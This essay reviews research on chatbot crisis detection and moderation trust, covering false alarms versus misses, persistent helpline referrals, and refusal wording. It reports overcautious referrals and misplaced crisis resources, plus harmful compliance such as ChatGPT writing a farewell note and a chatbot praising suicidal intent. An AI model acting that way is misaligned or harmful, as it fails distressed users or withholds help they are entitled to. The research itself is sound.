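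TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes a paying subscriber who complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers", and notes that nobody could turn off the model switching. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a user described the substitute model as more limited and filtered, and said it disrupted ongoing work.

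These complaints are mostly about control. The subscribers had chosen and paid for one model and sometimes got another, which would have annoyed them even if the system had judged every message correctly. So the episode is better evidence of damaged trust in OpenAI's honesty than of how people react to being misread. The people complaining also weren't typical users. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's subreddit attracts highly engaged, technically skilled users, while most ChatGPT users never explore the different models. No survey seems to have measured users' trust before and after the change.

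Users may also misidentify what has changed in a chatbot. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, which many people had become attached to, users said that its successors lacked its empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) ran GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios, five times each, and scored 2,100 replies. The models showed about the same empathy but differed in how they balanced caution and engagement, such as how readily they gave advice and how early they detected a crisis. A user who calls a chatbot cold may therefore be reacting to its caution. But the researchers scored the models' replies and didn't ask users about them, so people may have noticed a loss of warmth that the scoring missed.

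### Being told repeatedly to call a helpline

The 53 people surveyed in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had all turned to a chatbot during what they considered a mental health crisis, so a referral wasn't strictly a false alarm for them. But the survey defined a crisis broadly, and only four said they were actively suicidal at the time. Others had fought with their family, discovered a partner's infidelity or simply felt overwhelmed.

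One respondent kept getting frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep without calling one. None of the 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after the conversation, even when the chatbot had repeatedly recommended it. More than half had never contacted one.

This doesn't prove that referrals never work. By the rule of three used for the Ash audit, zero in 53 is compatible with a true rate of up to almost 6%. The rate could be higher among people who received a referral, since the survey doesn't establish how many did. Each respondent also described only one memorable conversation, and people who called a helpline and found it useful might have stopped turning to AI.

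Some respondents were open to help. After talking to the chatbot, 22% tried a coping technique it had suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend, relative or other peer. 79% were satisfied with the conversation. All the respondents already used AI in a crisis, so the sample probably left out people who had given up on chatbots after a bad experience.

The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts and concluded that a chatbot should prepare people to seek help as well as tell them where to find it. It could help them work out whom to contact and practise what to say. One expert suggested asking whether the user had a person or place they could go to for support the next day. Asking this is also a milder mistake if the chatbot has misread someone. The grieving woman could say she was seeing her sister tomorrow and continue the conversation.

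### What happens when the user says no

If a referral is a mistake, the user will probably decline it. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) report in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that what happens next depends heavily on the chatbot. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. Each began with a statement about suicide, from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the scripted user declined, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and talked about medieval history.

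The chatbots recommended outside help in the first reply in 99.7% of the conversations, but they differed widely in how long they kept recommending it after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped at the first refusal, continuing after an average of 0.01 refusals out of a possible ten. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued after an average of 9.94. The table shows how five of the chatbots responded as the user declined help.

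| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies urging outside help | Replies asking about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 43.1% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 2.6% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stopped referring users to help but kept asking whether they were safe, while Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped asking but kept referring them. Either would irritate a user who had been misread. In 53.6% of the conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the user had asked to talk about something else, so a misread user who changed the subject might still be given a crisis number.

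Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Asking could be valuable when a chatbot is unsure, because a frightened user could explain the obstacle, and a user the chatbot had misread could say so.

The audit can't show how chatbots handle false alarms, since the user disclosed suicidal thoughts in every script. The ten scripted refusals were lines like "I don't want to talk to anyone else", and none corrected the chatbot with something like "I was joking" or "I meant that I miss my brother". A chatbot that backs down after any refusal would suit people it had misread but might leave people in danger without help. A better one would respond differently to a correction than to a refusal, but we don't know which of the 17 chatbots do.

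The chatbots persisted somewhat longer when the user's statement was more serious, through an average of 3.01 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.27 after a statement of intent. But the choice of chatbot mattered far more. In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer one gave up sooner, and in OpenAI's two pairs persistence fell by about half. The researchers can't say why. They tested the models without the extra instructions and safety layers that companies may add to their apps, so ordinary users may see different behaviour.

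### Why reassurance can undo a therapy exercise

A chatbot can also do harm by comforting someone whose distress is part of their treatment. In prolonged exposure, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail as if it were happening now. The therapist regularly asks how distressed they are and keeps them engaged with the memory. Patients are meant to learn from experience that they can bear the distress without anyone soothing it.

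If the therapist interrupts at the most distressing moment to say "you are safe" and directs the patient's attention to the room, the patient feels better because they have escaped the memory. This relief rewards avoidance, which the treatment is trying to reduce. The patient also loses the chance to learn that they could have coped without being rescued. Something similar can happen in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where asking for reassurance is a common compulsion. An advocate interviewed for *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* suggested that a chatbot should sometimes help the person accept not knowing.

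In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) gave four models 250 simulated moments from prolonged exposure therapy. In one, a patient recalling a car crash was facing oncoming traffic in the memory and rated their distress at eight. The reference answer only asked for a distress rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the patient to notice their feet on the floor, assured them they were safe, and mentioned emergency services and a crisis line. In another, it told a patient remembering a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities at the scene.

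Three AI judges assessed the replies and, among those they considered inappropriate, identified 274 cases of crisis resources inserted into an exercise where they didn't belong. Gemini accounted for 139, Qwen 3.5 122B for 83, GPT-OSS-20B for 50 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for two. These appear to be counts of judges' verdicts, so one reply could be counted up to three times, and the totals don't directly measure how often each model made the mistake. Premature attempts to bring the patient back to the present were more common, with 474 cases across Gemini, Qwen and GPT-OSS.

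Sonnet did much worse in a second test, which used a different kind of therapy exercise in which the models had to challenge an unhelpful thought and offer a more balanced one. When the researchers added a mention of self-harm thoughts to 29 of these exercises, judges found safety messages in 31% of Sonnet's replies and in none of the other three models' replies. The models' instructions were to mention crisis resources only if the danger was imminent. Even so, counting every check-in as a failure is odd, because a therapist who heard a client mention thoughts of self-harm would have good reason to ask about them. The models that carried on with the exercise may have missed something.

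There are other reasons to treat the study with caution. No human clinician rated the replies, and the AI judges often disagreed. One of them, GPT-5.4, approved 396 replies that another, Claude Opus 4.6, considered inappropriate, apparently because GPT-5.4 judged them as ordinary supportive conversation. The paper also gives two different appropriateness scores, 0.72 and 0.33, for Sonnet's replies in the highest-risk exposure scenarios. And although the title names safety training as the cause, the researchers compared four finished models, not the same model with and without that training.

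The examples are still convincing because the chatbots plainly responded to a memory as if it were an emergency. A patient might also like these replies. All four models scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for acknowledging distress, so someone could come to trust a chatbot because it seems kind, even while it undermined their treatment.

### The case for referring anyway

The best reason to refer people to a human is that chatbots can't be relied on to manage a crisis. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), all six models tested sometimes fell short of support workers' standards, and missing real danger can lead to a death. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* also cites evidence that helplines reduce the immediate risk for people who contact them. One professional in the study by Tang and colleagues conceded that a referral might make users feel the AI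 was giving up on them, but said they could misinterpret any other reply too. She therefore thought referring them to a human was the safest default.

The classifier in the earlier worked example wrongly flagged about 7.4 people for each person it flagged correctly. Referring all of them is worthwhile if a referral helps a person at risk more than about 7.4 times as much as it harms someone who is fine. If only one in 20 people at risk acts on the referral, it must help that person about 148 times as much as a needless referral harms someone else. That seems plausible if the harm is a moment's irritation, but it is less obvious if the harm includes disrupting someone's therapy or making them stop confiding in anyone.

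Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a law known as SB 243, has required operators of some chatbots to maintain a protocol that includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, but excludes, for example, bots used only for customer service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

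The law doesn't require a referral for every sad remark, and the grieving woman's sentence wouldn't obviously count as an expression of suicidal thoughts. But the law gives operators a stronger incentive to avoid misses than false alarms, because an operator that fails to refer someone at risk may face a lawsuit, while a needless referral doesn't violate the law. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard replies that are easy to defend in court but ignore the user's circumstances.

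From July 2027, operators must also report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. The total alone won't show whether the referrals were justified, because an operator could raise it either by detecting more people in danger or by sending a hotline number to everyone who mentions a funeral.

A newer California law, SB 1119, makes false alarms riskier for young people. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. An alert could bring help to a child who would never have called a helpline, but it could also frighten a family over a song lyric or expose a teenager who uses a chatbot because they can't talk safely at home. One adult in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* had turned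 to a chatbot because they were LGBTQ+ and not yet out to family or friends.

### Do misread users disclose less?

People might naturally say less to a chatbot that has misread them, but nobody seems to have tested this in an experiment. The man who had been told to see a doctor became suspicious about what would happen to his information, but Tang and colleagues didn't measure whether he then shared less of it. A professional in the same study said that some clients vow never to tell her anything again when she has to report their suicidal intent. However, those clients were responding to a human who had recognised a real danger, and she could often repair the relationship afterwards.

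Other evidence is even less direct. In Ayabakan and colleagues' experiments, the people who expected to disclose less to a judgemental chatbot were only watching a video. Reddit users who post less after their content is removed are writing on a public forum rather than in a private conversation.

The effect could also be the opposite. If a chatbot wrongly treats someone as suicidal, they may explain at length that they are grieving and reveal more than they had planned. Or they may take the conversation elsewhere, as the woman who turned to Gemini did. ChatGPT would then have less information about her, but she would be no more isolated than before.

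Wrongly flagging users could do harm even if only some of them stop confiding in the chatbot. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly flags 9,985 people in a million. If a fifth of them stopped telling the chatbot how they feel, and 2% of that group later became suicidal, about 40 people would be in danger and would not tell the chatbot. If one in 20 of the 1,350 people it correctly flagged acted on the referral, about 68 would get help. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company can't assume a needless referral is harmless just because the user is fine at the time.

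Researchers could test the effect by having a chatbot misread harmless remarks from randomly chosen participants, then comparing what all participants tell it over the following weeks. They would have to exclude people whom the deception might hurt, but the question is mainly about those people. Companies could instead compare users whose messages scored just above a classifier's threshold for showing a crisis banner with users who scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar apart from the banner. If those who saw it later wrote less about their feelings, the banner might have discouraged them from doing so or it might have helped them, so the company would need to ask some of them why they wrote less.

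## When the system misses real danger

When a chatbot overlooks a warning, the user usually gets a fluent, sympathetic reply with no sign that anything went wrong, whereas someone who gets a needless crisis number knows at once that they were misread. For example, if a user wrote "I won't be a bother to anyone after the weekend", a chatbot might reply that everyone deserves a break and ask about their plans. A user who had hoped the chatbot would notice may decide that their situation can't be so serious, while one who had hoped to go unnoticed has no reason to complain.

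People can't learn from a miss they don't notice, and a kind reply may even raise their trust, as it seems to have done for the Ash user who left glowing feedback. False alarms are also far more common, outnumbering misses by about 67 to one in the earlier example of a classifier screening a million users. A company that relied on complaints to find its errors would hear a lot about false alarms and very little about misses.

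Clinicians, by contrast, consider a missed suicide risk worse than a false alarm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a scoring guide called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Under the guide, failing to recognise a possible sign of suicide risk has "high potential for harm", while detecting risk where there is none is only "suboptimal". Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1. All six raters and most of the researchers worked for Spring Health, and the raters had practised with the guide beforehand, so other clinicians might agree less.

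### Tests with scripted messages

*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation* (Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, 2025) reports how 29 chatbots responded to a fixed series of messages, based on a standard clinical scale, that suggested increasing suicide risk. None responded adequately; 15 gave marginal responses and 14 gave inadequate ones. According to Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026), 24 of the chatbots were designed for mental health, and the other five were general-purpose models, including ChatGPT and Gemini. One chatbot responded to a statement of suicidal intent by praising the user's determination.

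None of the chatbots was rated adequate, but at least some noticed the danger, since 23 suggested emergency care. Of those 23, 18 first gave a number for another country. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many defaulted to American numbers, and that only slightly more than half gave the right local number even after the user had named a country. Giving a number that doesn't work is a serious fault, but a different one from overlooking the message, and a user who never dials the number won't discover either fault.

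Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested more messages on fewer models. They took 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and had a language model label each one as either no crisis or one of six kinds: suicidal ideation, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. Five models then answered each message three times, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate).

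The share of answers that were harmful ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. But about 60% of the messages involved no crisis, so these overall rates understate how often the models gave harmful answers to messages that did. On self-harm messages, 17.5% of Grok's answers were harmful, compared with 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for gpt-4o-mini and 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. On suicidal ideation, the rate was 6.4% for Grok and 0.35% for gpt-5-nano, which never exceeded 1.2% in any category.

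These are rates of harmful answers, which overlap with misses but aren't the same thing. The study's closest evidence on misses is that all five models handled indirect messages badly. When a user asked for information without mentioning distress, the models were more likely to give a neutral, factual answer, even though language models could label such messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them. So a model that can detect danger may still not use that ability when it answers. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

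Grok often gave a brief caution and then did what the user had asked. This may be worse for trust than a cold reply, because the caution makes it look as if the system has considered the user's safety.

The AI judge in this study was gpt-4o-mini, which had also sorted the messages and was one of the five models under test. Its scores were within one point of the human experts' scores 84% of the time, while the experts were that close to each other 95% of the time. The models are also old, dating from 2024 and 2025, and gpt-5-nano was the smallest of its family, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's leading chatbots perform.

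### Danger that emerges over a conversation

People sometimes reveal a crisis gradually over several messages. In *TherapyProbe*, Chandra, Navneet and Zhang (2026) tested three open-source mental health chatbots that had given appropriate crisis resources 85% to 92% of the time in response to direct statements about suicide. They then had a language model play patients who revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over many turns, and all three chatbots sometimes failed to recognise the growing danger.

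In the most common failure, the simulated patient expressed hopelessness and the chatbot said the feeling was understandable. It responded the same way when the patient disclosed something darker. After 12 to 15 turns, the patient was more hopeless than at the start. Each reply seemed caring when read alone, but all three mental health practitioners who reviewed examples found them concerning.

Chandra and colleagues searched specifically for failures, so the 67 failing conversation paths they found can't be used to estimate how often real conversations go wrong. They also programmed the simulated patients to trust the chatbot more, and become less distressed, after an empathic reply. Real people may well do the same, but the researchers didn't test this.

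In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of conversation length in a much larger experiment. They inserted 400 statements at different points in therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, then asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify which statements expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers used the F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The models' scores fell as the conversations lengthened, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns.

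Even at 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average. The decline depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and repeating the instructions brought performance on therapy transcripts nearly back to its starting level. A chatbot in ordinary use has a harder job than these models had, because nobody instructs it to look for suicidal thoughts in a particular sentence.

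Someone might test a chatbot early on, perhaps by mentioning a bad night, and reasonably trust it if it responds well. But a system that responds well to the tenth message may gradually become less alert to danger by the two-hundredth. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin (2026) cites a 40-turn test by OpenAI in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version held steady. Developers can evidently reduce the problem, but users have no easy way of knowing whether it has been reduced in the chatbot they use.

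### What newer models still overlook

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the broadest of these tests in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 users in crisis and 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. It found that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users to human support more often than older models did. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

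The remaining failures often occurred when the user presented a practical task. Recent models would still help with fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and occasionally with farewell notes. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios (*Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, 2026). A reply that helps with the task may also urge the user to seek support, which improves on older models but sends a mixed message. In a separate test, the company Mpathic put six models through 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that these models mostly avoided dangerous answers but also struggled when risk appeared subtly or built up slowly.

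Transluce also found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, consumer apps weren't generally safer than the same models accessed directly by developers. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. In March 2026, the researchers asked five models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, through both routes. For the questions that clinicians considered riskiest to answer, the apps gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% through developer access.

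Both results could be right. Cantor and colleagues sent isolated questions, many of them openly about suicide, which an app's extra safeguards can catch fairly easily. Transluce's simulated users held long conversations in which the danger was often less obvious. If that explains the difference, the safeguards work best on the messages users would most expect a chatbot to notice, and users who see them work could easily overestimate how much else they catch.

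### Noticing the danger and leaving out the help

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) separates recognising a crisis from responding to it well. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, along with criteria for a good final reply. Most of the conversations had one or three user messages. Three AI judges checked the replies of 25 models against the criteria. The table shows the share of criteria that models met, weighted by importance.

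| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Direct the user to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The median model did much better at compassion than at de-escalation. Users can judge whether a reply is compassionate, but few know what a crisis counsellor would have added.

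Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one recommended step towards getting help 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help, and 82% did so in the final reply. Most of the omissions were therefore incomplete or generic advice. Compassionate replies that failed to recognise the crisis were more dangerous but rarer.

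Most of the models' omissions seem to occur even though the models can tell a good reply from a poor one. The researchers showed 22 of the models their own deficient replies next to replies that met the missing criterion. In cases accounting for about 85% of the lost score, the model identified the better reply when told the criterion, but didn't choose it when simply asked which message to send. Sometimes it argued that leaving the step out was right. It might occasionally have been correct, since the criteria reflect individual clinicians' judgement and the researchers found only weak evidence that the total score matches clinicians' overall opinion of a reply.

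Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest overall, with 88.4%. It also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length would have dropped it to seventh. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, but someone in distress may not read it.

### Telling a chatbot and nobody else

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (MPR News, 2026) draws on nearly 1,800 pages of conversations that her best friend found on her laptop months later. Rottenberg used ChatGPT for recipes, job applications and ideas for a puppy's name. She also used a prompt she found on Reddit to instruct it to act as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry she was having suicidal thoughts.

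She had people she could have told. She was living with her parents, who had surrounded her with support, and seeing a human therapist. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression. None of them knew how serious it was. Her mother, Laura Reiley, now thinks her daughter was deeply ashamed of struggling after a life of success.

ChatGPT acknowledged Rottenberg's suicidal thoughts, told her she was brave to share them, and recommended professional help, a safety plan and the 988 line. It is unclear whether she ever called the line. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said that the chatbot responded to her requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. The chatbot didn't find out why she was unwilling to tell her therapist. It twice refused to write a farewell note, but wrote one when she asked a third time.

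Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress in her relationships and might be alive. That is possible, but nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done instead. People concealed suicidal thoughts from their families and therapists long before chatbots existed. The conversations can't establish why she died, although they show that she confided in the chatbot.

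They also show that a person can rely on a system heavily in one way and little in another. Rottenberg disclosed a great deal to ChatGPT but apparently followed little of its advice, which her mother found easy to ignore because it came in long lists of bullet points. Confiding in a system also doesn't prove overtrust. She may have believed, mistakenly, that Harry would keep her safe, or she may only have trusted it, correctly, to listen without telling anyone.

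There is little evidence about other users. Chandra and colleagues cite a study in which 18 of 24 users of the mental health chatbots Woebot and Wysa said they had formed a bond with them. Such a bond might lead to overtrust. To show that it does, researchers would have to ask users how confident they are that a chatbot would notice if they were in danger, then compare the answers with how often it does. Researchers didn't ask any users this in the tests described above, because nearly all the "users" were scripts, old messages or other language models.

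In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, which lets a user nominate someone whom the company may alert if a conversation suggests a serious risk of self-harm. A small team reviews each case first. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that people can easily get around the feature by using another account. It might have helped in a case like Rottenberg's, where the chatbot identified the suicidal thoughts, but it can't help when ChatGPT misses the danger, because the alert process starts only after ChatGPT detects it.

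### When a platform rejects a report of abuse

When content moderation misses real danger, someone often notices. A person who reports a threat finds out if the platform leaves it up, and may receive a notice that it doesn't break the rules.

Such rejections can be common. *Failure to Protect* (2021), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that five social media platforms took no action on 84% of the 714 antisemitic posts the group reported to them. The group chose the posts and decided for itself that they broke the rules, so the figure doesn't show how often platforms miss hate speech in general. But it suggests why people who report abuse might not expect platforms to act.

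Rejecting a report can also change how people understand what happened to them. For *Classification and Its Consequences for Online Harassment* (2017), Blackwell, Dimond and colleagues interviewed 18 users of HeartMob, a site that supports people facing online harassment. They found that labelling an experience as harassment could validate it, and that withholding the label could invalidate it. A platform may intend a rejection only as a decision about its rules, but the person who sent the report may take it to mean that the abuse wasn't abuse. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, this would damage belief in the platform's benevolence as well as its ability.

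These interviews don't measure how far trust falls after a rejection. The experiments on moderation are little help here because their participants hadn't asked anyone to protect them.

People who report abuse also see an unrepresentative sample of what the system does. Suppose users send 1,000 threats and a filter removes 950 before anyone reads them. The recipients report the other 50, and a second check upholds 30 of the reports. The platform has acted on 98% of the threats, but 40% of the people who reported one had their report rejected. Their distrust is a fair response to what they saw, though it would be undertrust if they applied it to the filter as a whole. Chatbot users have the reverse problem because they don't see the failures that matter most.

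A platform is sometimes right to reject a report, because a message can be cruel without breaking a rule. But people may conclude from any rejection, right or wrong, that reporting is pointless. If they stop reporting, the platform loses one of its few sources of information about what its filter misses.

### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

Research on alarms compares the two errors more directly. Much of it concerns the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms or respond late because earlier ones were false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students perform a demanding task while responding to alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be genuine. Someone who answers 75% of alarms without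 knowing which are real will ignore a quarter of the real ones.

False alarms don't always lead people to ignore real ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts, 45% of them false, that warned air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored genuine ones or reacted to them more slowly. They could watch the traffic themselves and had often acted before the alert came.

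In *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when there is none. This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual one. The distinction has shaped research on how people respond to warnings. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance, because people stop believing the alarm, and misses to reduce reliance, because people stop assuming they are safe when no alarm sounds.

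In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested whether the two are separate. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while also monitoring a system for faults with an automated aid. Some had an aid prone to false alarms and others had one prone to misses. The misses appeared to reduce only reliance. The false alarms reduced both, and harmed overall performance more. So false alarms also made participants trust the aid less when it was silent, even though an aid that sounds too readily is unlikely to miss much. Perhaps they concluded that it was a bad aid. Because so few students were divided among several conditions, the absence of an effect of misses on compliance is less certain than the effects the researchers did find.

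Among the people involved with moderation systems and chatbots, human reviewers most resemble these participants. The earlier classifier had a precision of 12%. If reviewers acted on only 12% of its flags and chose them at random, they would dismiss 88% of the flagged people who were in danger. Reviewers can read the messages, so like the air traffic controllers, they should do much better if they have enough time and can see enough of the conversation.

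The results apply less well to the people whose words the system judges. The students could check the display and discover that the aid had missed a fault, but a chatbot user has nothing similar to check. In Meyer's terms, a user relies on the chatbot when they take its calm reply as a sign that nothing is seriously wrong, and a miss won't weaken that reliance unless somebody else points it out. The laboratory finding that misses reduce reliance probably applies better to people whose abuse reports a platform has rejected. They might respond by blocking strangers or making their accounts private.

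Compliance also means something different here. The students responded to an alarm to find out whether something was wrong, but a chatbot user can usually judge their own state better than the system can. Users may ignore a crisis referral because they are fine, but people in real distress also decline referrals out of shame or fear of the police. A low response rate therefore isn't evidence of a cry-wolf effect. When a platform deletes a post, the user has no choice about whether to comply.

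Still, one part of the result by Dixon and colleagues seems likely to hold. If false alarms make people doubt a system even when it is silent, a user who has received several needless crisis numbers may also stop believing its ordinary, friendly replies. That would reduce overtrust for a poor reason, and the user would be no better at recognising when the system misses real danger.

Laboratory experiments also leave out the possibility that false alarms cause later misses. People whom a system has misread may say less the next time, giving it less evidence of danger, whereas a faulty gauge's readings don't depend on its earlier false alarms.

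## How the wording of a refusal or a cautious reply affects trust

A chatbot that can't tell what a user means still has to reply, and its developers can influence how. Suppose someone asks how best to recover deleted messages from a phone. They may have lost the last texts a parent sent them, or they may have taken a partner's phone to read what the partner deleted. The table shows six ways to reply, with invented wording.

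| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with a reason | "I can't help with that, because it could expose someone's private messages." |
| Redirection | "I can't explain how to recover messages, but I can show you how to back up a phone." |
| Partial answer | "Recovery is sometimes possible, depending on the phone, its settings and how much time has passed." |
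| Full answer | "Look in the recently deleted folder first. If they aren't there, restore a backup from before you lost them." |
| Clarifying question | "Is it your own phone, or are you helping someone with theirs?" |

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested all of these except the clarifying question. They count the partial answer as a refusal because it seems cooperative but leaves out the useful details.

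### How people rated the replies

The 480 participants, all in the United States, each put eight questions to what looked like four chatbots, though GPT-4o had written the replies in advance. Participants were given a motive to imagine for each question. For a question about deleted messages, the motive was either to help a relative recover lost family photos and messages or to expose someone's private conversations. Half of the participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and refusals when it was harmful, while the other half got the reverse. All participants rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are derived from the study's regression results.

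| Reply | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Willingness to use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and a partial answer lowered it by 1.41. On every other rating, the partial answer's negative effect was also less than half that of the direct refusal.

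The participants didn't rate their trust. The nearest measure is their willingness to use the chatbot again, which is a form of intended reliance.

### Does wording matter more than detecting intent?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the user's motive had a negligible effect, and that developers should focus on writing thoughtful refusals rather than detecting harmful intent. In their main analysis, motive explained at most 2.3% of the variation in any rating. But that analysis controlled for whether participants thought the chatbot should have complied and how well the reply matched their expectations. Someone with a harmful motive has more reason to expect a refusal. If motive affects satisfaction by changing what people expect, the analysis would miss most of its effect.

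Another regression in the paper makes it possible to work out average satisfaction for each motive separately:

| Reply | Harmless motive | Harmful motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial answer | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

People disliked a direct refusal more when their motive was harmless than when it was harmful. They also rated it less ethically appropriate, at an average of 3.1 compared with 4.1 when the motive was harmful. Each average was based on about 240 ratings, so a difference of a whole point is very unlikely to be due to chance.

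Zheng and colleagues say the opposite, that people with a harmful motive reacted worse to refusals. They seem to have relied only on the regression's terms for harmful motive. The regression also includes a separate penalty for replies that didn't suit the motive, which applies to every refusal of a harmless request. Adding all the terms gives the averages above, which agree with the study's overall averages for each type of reply.

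A harmless user is 2.4 points more satisfied with a partial answer than with a direct refusal. If the system recognises that the user is harmless and answers in full, the gain over a direct refusal is 3.9 points. Switching from direct refusals to partial answers would therefore raise harmless users' average satisfaction by roughly as much as eliminating 60% of the false alarms. This large benefit supports the advice to take wording seriously.

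Participants were almost as satisfied with a full answer when they were pretending to plan something harmful as when they were not, so a chatbot that never refused anybody would have scored best. Satisfaction doesn't measure the harm that refusals are meant to prevent, so these results don't show that intent detection matters less. Zheng and colleagues write that accurate intent detection "still adds substantial value".

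The wording also probably doesn't explain most of the difference in satisfaction. A direct refusal, a refusal with a reason and a redirection all withhold what the user asked for, and their satisfaction scores were within 0.8 points of one another. The partial answer scored almost 1.3 points higher than the best of them, perhaps simply because people got some of the information they wanted.

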